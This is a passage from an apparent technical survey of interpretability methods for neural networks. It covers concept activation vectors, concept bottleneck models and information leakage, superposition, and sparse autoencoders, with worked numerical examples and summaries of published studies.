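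#### Correlated concepts

The standard example comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without it. Suppose the first number of an activation measures how much a picture contains a wolf's body and the second how much snow it contains. The wolf photographs average (1, 0.9) and random photographs average (0, 0.1). The concept vector, computed as the difference of means, is (1, 0.8), which points almost as much towards snow as towards wolves. If a classifier responds only to snow, with gradient (0, 1), its sensitivity to "wolf" is 0.8 for every image and the TCAV score is 1, which would wrongly reassure a user that the classifier relies on the wolf's body. If the negative examples are instead other animals in equally snowy places, with an average of (0, 0.9), the vector becomes (1, 0) and the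 sensitivity is 0.

Here the two concepts do have separate directions, and the problem comes from the examples. A network can also merge two concepts' directions during training. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When red things and triangles appeared only together, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were nearly as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept's vector. The "red" vector also pointed away from the vectors for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue and not green".

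In a milder version of the data, triangles came in several colours but every red shape was a triangle. The concept "red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading, arguing that the network was unlikely to be using red because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. This argument isn't conclusive, because when every red shape is a triangle, a network can treat red as evidence for a triangle without making mistakes. Testing the network on images of striped red squares could show whether it uses red.

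The choice of negative examples mattered in a medical test on a network that detects melanoma. Vectors for clinical concepts separated their examples with only 50–65% accuracy when trained against random images, and 60–75% when trained against images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent. Vectors for possible confounders, such as a ruler in the picture or dark corners, reached 80–90%. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that with both probes and concept vectors, a concept's score includes contributions from whatever the concept is correlated with.

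#### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one dimension. For example, the seven days of the week can be placed evenly on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it measures how far a day is from Monday but not whether it comes before or after. A rotation moves every day to the next one. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, because getting from Monday to Tuesday takes (−0.38, 0.78), while getting from Thursday to Friday takes (0, −0.87).

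Engels and colleagues (2024) found such circles for days and months in language models including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed by intervention that models used them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A linear probe would not have revealed the circles. A probe for "Monday" that checks whether the projection exceeds 0.8 is right every time, and so are similar probes for the other six days. Because the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, linear methods can read both coordinates. A defender of the hypothesis can therefore keep the claim of linear readout, but has to give up the idea of one direction per concept.

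#### Concept manifolds

The circle is one case of a *concept manifold*, a curve or surface in activation space where position encodes a concept's value. Age, size and hue all vary continuously and might produce such curves. Suppose a model represents a size s between 0 and 1 as the point (s, s²). The vector from the smallest size to the largest is (1, 1). Steering halfway along this vector from the smallest size gives (0.5, 0.5), but the model represents medium size as (0.5, 0.25). The steered activation doesn't correspond to any size, so later layers may treat it unpredictably.

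A similar difficulty is that a concept's direction can depend on where the concept appears in the image. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, "striped" vectors made from examples with stripes on the left got high scores for the class "striped triangles on the left", while those made from examples with stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors.

A concept's direction also changes from layer to layer. If a layer applies ReLU to a single number, adding 1 before the ReLU raises the output by 1 when the number is 2 but leaves it unchanged when the number is −3, so no fixed addition after the ReLU has the same effect on both inputs. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding a vector in one layer can be equivalent to adding a fixed vector in a later layer for all inputs only if the computation between them is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each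 step along the first vector. In their network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative one at the next, although probes detected crosses with over 93% accuracy at both. Such complete disagreement was rare, affecting 5.5% of class and concept pairs in the artificial pictures and 2.1% in a sample from ImageNet.

Extensions of the single vector handle some of these cases. Regression concept vectors represent concepts that vary by degree, and concept activation regions replace the flat boundary with a curved one. Nicolson and colleagues recommend keeping the vectors but computing them at several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting which parts of the image a vector depends on.

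### Sets of concepts that suffice or are needed

TCAV tests one concept at a time, but several combinations of concepts may produce the same output from a classifier. For example, a classifier might output "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both sea and a mast. If an image contains all three, erasing any one concept leaves the output unchanged, as with the redundant hidden units described earlier.

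Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts instead. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased, where minimal means that no concept can be dropped without losing this property. The ship picture has two, {harbour} and {sea, mast}. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. The ship picture also has two of these, {harbour, sea} and {harbour, mast}.

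Canizales and colleagues take their concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder, so they need no example images. They use a linear map to convert the classifier's activation into CLIP's space, erase concepts there, and use a second map to convert the result back for the classifier's last layers. One of their three erasure methods sets the projections on the erased concepts to zero and keeps the projections on the others. For the activation (3, 4) and the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the projections are 3 and 5. Erasing the first concept and keeping the second projection at 5 gives (0, 6.25). The erasure lengthens the activation because the two directions overlap, and with many overlapping concepts it may produce activations that no image would.

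A vocabulary of n concepts has 2ⁿ subsets, and in principle each candidate set must be checked against every combination of the remaining concepts. The search avoids these checks by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so each candidate needs only one run of the classifier's last layers. A classifier that treats some concept as evidence against the class could violate the assumption, though Canizales and colleagues report evidence supporting it for their models.

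They tested CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images, with 150 to 300 concepts. Each test concerned one behaviour, such as correctly recognising cars or mistaking lakes for pasture. The search sometimes produced thousands of explanations, but for most behaviours ten or fewer covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. The most frequent explanations were mostly the same in two separate halves of the images. These results apply only to images on which the classifier's prediction stayed the same after the mapping and erasure steps with all concepts kept. They dropped one erasure method for VGG19 because it changed the prediction too often even before erasing anything.

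Some of the most common explanations included seemingly irrelevant concepts. The top explanations for CLIP's recognition of annual crops in satellite images included "fairy" and "coal", and one explanation for ships combined "sausage" with "boat", "sea" and "wreck". Canizales and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant, and found that many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. They interpret this as a sign of spurious reasoning in the classifiers. VGG19 had the lowest share of plausible explanations, but they acknowledge that this may be due to the linear maps to and from CLIP rather than VGG19 itself.

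## Models that predict through named concepts

TCAV and related methods look for concepts in a network that wasn't trained on them. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts, then predicts the label from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept values and f turns those values into a label. To build one from an ordinary network, they resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and add a loss that trains each neuron to match the annotations for its concept. Only the training images need these annotations.

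Suppose a model has two concepts and recognises a bird species by the score

2 · (red wing) + 1 · (hooked beak) − 1.5,

answering "yes" when the score is positive. For one photograph, g outputs 0.2 for "red wing" and 0.9 for "hooked beak", so the score is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.2 and the answer is "no". A birdwatcher who can see that the wing is red, despite the bad light, sets the first value to 1. The score becomes 2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.4 and the answer changes to "yes". She doesn't need to know the species to make this correction.

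Correcting a concept's value shows how the model's label depends on that value, but this dependence need not match cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Giving the model the right value for swelling could still improve its prediction.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes:

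- *Independent* training fits g to the concept annotations and f to the true concept values. f receives g's predictions only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A very large λ approaches sequential training, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

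They tried all three on two datasets. One had 36,369 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had graded the severity of arthritis and ten signs of it, such as bone spurs. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. For example, if most crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave all crows that label.

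| Model | X-ray grade (root mean square error, scale 0–3) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, where radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

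The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. If the relevant concepts are known in advance, training a network on them works better than looking for them afterwards.

### Correcting concepts by hand

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the annotated ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. They call the bird results optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and the annotations assume that all birds of a species look alike.

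The independent model did best when every concept was corrected, because its f had learned from true values. In the other two schemes, f learns from g's outputs, which may be distributed differently. For example, if g never outputs more than 0.4 for "red wing", even on red wings, f has never been trained on a 1 for that concept and may predict poorly when a correction supplies one. One joint model, trained on the X-rays with a small λ of 0.01, made slightly larger errors after correction than before.

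Replacing the X-ray model's f, a small multi-layer network, with a linear one also made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The result is awkward because a linear f is the easiest kind to interpret.

With a linear f, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept value adds to the score for any input, as in the red-wing example. This exactness applies only to the last step. The concept values come from g, a large convolutional network that is as opaque as any other. It could detect "red wing" from the wing, the scenery or both.

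An experiment with pasted backgrounds suggests that scenery affects the concept predictor g. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in the training images and reassigned the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background. But they got about 7% of the concepts wrong, up from 3% on the original photographs. Some of that increase may come from the pasting itself.

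### Concepts without annotators

Few datasets come with concept annotations. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) does not need them. The method freezes a trained network, projects its activations onto a set of concept activation vectors, and trains only a final classifier on the projections. If there are no example images for a concept such as "stripes", CLIP's text encoder can supply the vector.

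Label-free concept bottleneck models, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2023, also automate the choice of concepts. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class name, CLIP scores every training image against every concept, and a linear layer on top of the frozen network learns to reproduce those scores. A later variant, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description.

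*Concepts from Representations* (2026) derives its concepts from images instead. It breaks CLIP's image vectors into a sparse set of directions, has a multimodal language model name each one from the images that score highest on it, and discards names for things that aren't visible in an image or are only part of the background. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generates the final classifier's weights from text, so a user can add a class by describing it.

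Published accuracies for these models are hard to compare because the underlying networks differ. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists 72.0% on ImageNet for the label-free model and 84.0% for LaBo, which also uses concepts written by a language model. The paper also compares models built on the same image network, using ImageNet100, a 100-class subset. A linear classifier on the network's activations reached 91.3%, and a bottleneck model reached 82.3%. Also training the bottleneck's final layer to imitate the linear classifier's outputs raised its accuracy to 85.5%.

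Text Bottleneck Models, an early design for text, had GPT-4 label the concepts in every sample, which limited its tests to 250 samples. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) doesn't need GPT-4's labels, handles datasets of more than 500,000 samples, and extends the method from classifying text to generating it. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) inserts a concept layer into a protein language model, so that changing a concept value controls the whole sequence the model generates. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that many text designs have only one concept stage, near the output, so most of the computation happens before any named concept appears.

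### What leaks through a concept value

The main objection to concept bottleneck models is *leakage*, where a predicted concept value carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose two equally common species both have hooked beaks, and g outputs 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. The true value is 1 for both, so it can't distinguish them, but an f trained on g's outputs can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.8. The explanation would attribute the prediction to the hooked beak, when the useful information was whatever made g's outputs differ.

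Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits of information one quantity carries about another. In this example, the true concept carries 0 bits about the species and the predicted value carries 1. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines *task leakage* as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the label Y than the true concept C does. It defines *inter-concept leakage* as a predicted value carrying more information about other concepts than the true value does.

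*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicted "male" partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". This kind of leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it can go unnoticed. The paper's LEAK score compares how well the predicted and the true concepts predict the label. It sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the label and averages the gaps where the predicted concepts do better.

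A low leakage score does not prove that a bottleneck works. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed task leakage for four designs, with one training run each. The standard model scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector instead of a single number, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design called ProbCBM scored 0.108. ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

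One countermeasure is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the beak example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the difference disappears. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way of limiting information. It calls a representation *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about the concept, and *minimal* if it keeps only that information. Training g to predict concepts accurately encourages representations to be sufficient but does much less to make them minimal.

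Independent training also helps, because an f trained on true values can't learn to use the extra information in g's outputs. It was less accurate than joint training on the birds, though leakage may explain some of the difference. Neither remedy fully prevents leakage. If g wrongly detects a red wing in every photograph taken over water, the rounded value still carries information about the habitat, which a classifier trained on it could use to guess the species.

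### Random words as concepts

Leakage can be so extensive that the concepts' names hardly affect accuracy. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) built bottlenecks from CLIP's similarity scores between an image and each phrase in a list, with a linear classifier on top. They compared bird attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five random English words. The random phrases classified birds as well as GPT-3's when there were 512 of them and nearly as well with 256, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

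Yan and colleagues suspect that this happens because CLIP's vectors for random phrases are nearly perpendicular, so projections onto enough of them preserve the whole image vector. In a two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 1) has projections of 2.6 and 1.8 onto the perpendicular directions "teapot" (0.6, 0.8) and "verdict" (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each direction by its projection and adding the results gives back (3, 1), so no information is lost. A classifier that scores the activation as 3 − 1 = 2 can get the same score from the projections, as −0.2 × 2.6 + 1.4 × 1.8.

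Random words are a worse substitute for relevant concepts when the list is short. Phrases that combined colours with "wings" gave lower accuracy than random words on long lists but higher accuracy on short ones. Yan and colleagues also searched GPT-3's attributes for the most useful ones. The classifier recognised 60.3% of birds from the 200 species using 32 of them, compared with 64.1% using 400 attributes.

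Tapli and colleagues found the same problem in bottlenecks whose concept layer learns to imitate a vision-language model's scores. Linear versions reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. In these versions, the concept layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W_c and the classifier multiplies the result by W_f, so the whole model computes W_f W_c h, which is the same as multiplying h by a single matrix. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is redundant. That conclusion is too strong for short concept lists, because a model with 64 concepts can pass on at most 64 independent numbers. This limit fits the drop that Yan and colleagues found.

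To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the concept layer so that the two steps no longer merge into one matrix. With this change, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. The choice of concepts therefore affects the result, but this doesn't show that each value matches the concept it is named for, and Tapli and colleagues say that leakage in their final models still needs study.

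They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and calculates their entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out, and its maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller for birds, with 4.31 for human-annotated attributes and 4.49 for Roman law.

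### Testing post-hoc concepts against known values

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, evaluated the concept values without the final classifier. They call a concept layer faithful if it has the lowest possible expected error against the true concepts on the images the model will be used for.

They first explain why accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. If the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace of a layer, m random directions are almost always enough to recover them exactly, whatever the layer's dimension. If the activations lie on a curved surface, the number of directions needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the layer's. This may be why Yan and colleagues found that 256 random phrases did nearly as well as 512. On CIFAR-100, a set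 of small photographs in 100 classes, post-hoc models with concepts from three common sources were only marginally more accurate than random projections of the same size.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this directly with artificial pictures of a single object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task was to name the combination, and a random guess would be right one time in 36. Because they knew the true concepts, they could replace the trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concept values are right. Unlike a trained classifier, this rule can't learn to compensate for wrong concept values.

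| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image encoder | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

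The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, even when the concepts were badly wrong. Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural images, often failed to detect the concepts in these simple drawings. Its labels still produced 85% concept accuracy with an almost useless set of concepts, probably because only three concepts apply to each picture, so "absent" is usually the right answer.

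The 21% result comes from a mismatch between the pictures that define a concept and those in the task. Stripes in an abstract pattern may produce different activations from stripes on a square, even though "striped" means the same thing in both. To detect the mismatch without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and calculate 2(1 − 2ε) from its error rate ε. The value is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. It correlated above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy on the artificial pictures and above 0.85 in a test with bird photographs.

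When a vision-language model supplies the labels, the kind of mistake it makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. Suppose a "water" neuron has the value 1 for each of four pictures that contain water. If the model wrongly adds "boat" to two of them, the label errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The products of these errors and the neuron's values average 0.5, so training teaches the concept layer to associate "boat" with water. If the model instead wrongly adds "boat" to one picture and misses a real boat in another, the errors are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the products average zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that a linear concept layer stays faithful when the average product is zero for every neuron and concept.

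The researchers suggest ranking the models that supply labels by the correlation between their label errors and activations. Grounding DINO ranked best, with the lowest correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The fixed rule ranks them in the opposite order, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to which model to use. The artificial pictures may also exaggerate the problem for models trained on natural images. But all three models' errors also correlated with activations on the bird photographs, for the 50 attributes the researchers checked.

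Unfaithful concepts and leakage can occur separately. The concept layer trained on true labels for the same kind of picture made no mistakes, yet the trained classifier on top of it still used leaked information. The fixed rule can't use leaked information, but it was right only 21% of the time with concepts learned from different pictures. Checking a post-hoc model for both problems therefore requires at least some task images with true concept labels, though post-hoc methods were meant to work without them.

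## Sparse features found without a list of concepts

A concept bottleneck can use only the concepts on its list, but a trained network may rely on something nobody thought to list. Single neurons are the obvious place to look for it, and some match one clear property. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite curve detectors in image models as an example, but say such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a high value doesn't show which is in the picture.

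### Three features in two dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features along the vectors

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which have length one and lie 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the network projects the activation on the feature's direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are *interference*, and the ReLU cuts them to 0, so all three features read correctly. If the first two features are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every feature reads 0.

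Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely active. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs with at least one active feature have more than one. If each is active on half the inputs, the share is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of task. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the interference between them is positive (0.31). The ReLU alone doesn't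 remove this interference, but a negative bias b can. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives regular arrangements like these mathematically for networks that use their full capacity.

These networks were tiny and their features were artificial. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For example, two features along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) don't overlap, yet the first neuron responds to both.

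### Training a sparse autoencoder

To find feature directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few directions at a time. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = Dz + b.

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The columns together form the *dictionary*, which usually has several times as many features as the layer has dimensions. The model under study stays frozen while training minimises

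‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

over a large collection of its activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ.

The three vectors above show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so raising all three feature values by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The values (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild the activation (1, 0) exactly, but their penalties are λ and 2.5λ, so training favours the first. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Developers also fix the length of each column of D at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every feature value and doubling every column, without reducing the number of active features.

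The penalty has a side effect called *shrinkage*. If a feature's true value is 1 and nothing else is active, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE gives 0.9. Several variants avoid shrinkage by changing how the SAE decides which features are active. Suppose the encoder computes (5, 4, 3) for one input and (2, 1, 0.5) for another before this decision:

- *JumpReLU* SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. They set values below the threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged. If all thresholds are 2.5, the first input keeps all three values and the second keeps none.
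- *TopK* SAEs keep the k largest values for each input. With k = 2, they keep 5 and 4 for the first input and 2 and 1 for the second. This removes the need to tune λ.
- *BatchTopK* SAEs keep the largest values in a whole batch, with an average of k per input. Here they keep 5, 4, 3 and 2, so a complicated input can have more active features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that an input's features don't depend on the rest of the batch.

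JumpReLU has given the best reconstructions at equal sparsity, according to Barez and colleagues, but better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the features more useful. All these variants can waste part of the dictionary on *dead features*, which almost never activate. In poorly tuned SAEs, dead features make up 10–50% of the dictionary. A feature that never activates receives no gradient that could make it useful, so some developers periodically restart dead features using inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

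### Features in language models

The method attracted wide attention in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer language model. The layer's MLP had 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features. Some features responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features.

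One of these features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had learned only from text. To test the feature's effect, Templeton and colleagues fixed its value at ten times the highest value they had observed. If a feature with direction d has the value z, adding (c − z)d to the activation sets the value to c and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With the feature fixed this high, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes about, but weaker evidence about the feature's role in ordinary text, because the steering was so strong.

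Even these large dictionaries left a good deal unexplained. They accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report in a survey of the field. For another model, Gemma 2 9B, they cite a fitted curve for the unexplained share of the variance,

0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317),

where n is the number of features. Going from 16,000 features to a million lowers this share from about 31% to 22%. If the curve continues to hold, no dictionary of this kind gets below 18.6%, though that limit is an extrapolation.

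A high share of explained variance is also a doubtful goal, because the directions that vary most don't necessarily have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a case where the highest-variance direction at one point in a network had no effect on its behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE still devoted 593 features to this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output devoted two.

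### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which is called *splitting*. In Barez and colleagues' example, a feature for the word "bank" may become one feature for investment banks and another for river banks. This is an improvement if the model makes that distinction, but splitting can lower the training loss even when there is nothing to split. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations that formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Two features generated the data, but a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features got a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The number of features in a dictionary therefore depends on the width its developers chose and isn't a count of the model's own features.

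*Absorption* is a more troublesome failure because it creates exceptions that are easy to miss. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Because "short" also starts with S, its activation is (1, 1), while other S-words have the activation (1, 0). A dictionary with these two directions needs both features to reconstruct "short", at a penalty of 2λ. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone reconstructs (1, 1) exactly with a value of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is lower, but the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short". Anyone who looks at the inputs that activate this feature most will see only S-words and conclude that it detects all of them.

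Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues recount that a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", while a feature for that word did. Ablating the word's feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the word's feature eliminated the effect. This is strong evidence for one feature in one dictionary. Across many dictionaries, the measured absorption rate reached about 35% and rose with width and sparsity. However, the tests covered only first letters and depended on thresholds set by hand.

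*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another. The first few features must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. In the example, suppose the smallest group contains only "starts with S". If this feature is active on "short", the group reconstructs (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), a squared error of 1. If absorption silences the feature, the error is 2. This increase in error can outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty that absorption brings.

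In SAEBench, a benchmark that compares more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, Matryoshka SAEs led among large dictionaries on five of the measures, although their reconstructions were only average. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. However, a later audit of the benchmark advises against using two of the eight measures. On artificial data, one of those two scored the true feature values below the outputs of 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Matryoshka training also assumes that features come in levels from general to specific, and doesn't show that the model organises them this way. Its smallest groups may also merge features that often occur together, as narrow dictionaries tend to do.

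### Features in image encoders

SAEs work on any activations, including those of image models. For *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, an image encoder that learns from pictures without labels or captions. They report that some features used to classify an object were active everywhere in the picture except on the object. A heatmap of such a feature would highlight the background, even though the feature carries information about the object.

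An ordinary SAE gives each feature a single value per activation. If that activation summarises a whole image, the value measures how strongly the feature is present but not where it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) found that a standard SAE kept switching to different features as a handwritten digit moved across a picture. The paper's alternative gives each feature a map of values over the image, so the same features could follow the digit. A simpler way to keep some location information is to train the SAE on the activations of separate patches. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) did this for DINOv2, a vision transformer and SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP), and found that common quality measures for SAEs did not correlate with one another.

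#### One modality or two

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space, and on three other image-text models. They measured the share of each feature's activation that came from images. A feature that averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions, for example, has a share of 0.75. Almost all features had a share near 0 or 1, so a feature for a concept such as "dog" would typically respond either to images or to text.

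Yet many of these features had directions almost perpendicular to those that separate images from text. A two-dimensional example shows how such a feature can still respond to only one modality. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 for images and −1 for captions, and the second is 1 if there is a dog and 0 otherwise. A feature with the direction (0.2, 0.98) and a threshold of 1 is active for a picture of a dog, whose projection is 1.18, but not for a caption about one, whose projection is 0.78. A feature with the direction (−0.2, 0.98) and the same threshold is active for the caption but not the picture. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92 because both mostly encode "dog".

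Papadimitriou and colleagues find such pairs with a *bridge score*, which multiplies the similarity of two features' directions by the average product of their values on matching images and captions. A high score suggests that the pair helps the model match images with captions.

#### Different seeds

Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 activations, starting from different random weights. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched features. The average was 0.16 for all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest mean activation. These 512 accounted for about 99% of the total activation, so nearly all the differences between the SAEs were in features that were hardly active.

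This is reassuring for anyone who wants an overview of a model, but less so for someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that responds to an unusual safety problem. Barez and colleagues report that in language models, too, often fewer than half the features reappear with a different seed, and that common, clear features are more stable. In one study that Shi and colleagues discuss, the unstable features had little effect individually, but together they covered a similar subspace each time. The SAEs may have found the same information but divided it into features differently.

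*Archetypal* SAEs are meant to make dictionaries more stable. They require each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, which keeps features near the data. In the original comparison, two such dictionaries ended up similar, but they had also started out identical, according to a 2026 analysis by Brzozowski and Chung that Shi and colleagues cite. The analysis found that the constraint did not bring dictionaries closer together when they started from different points.

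#### Building sparsity into CLIP

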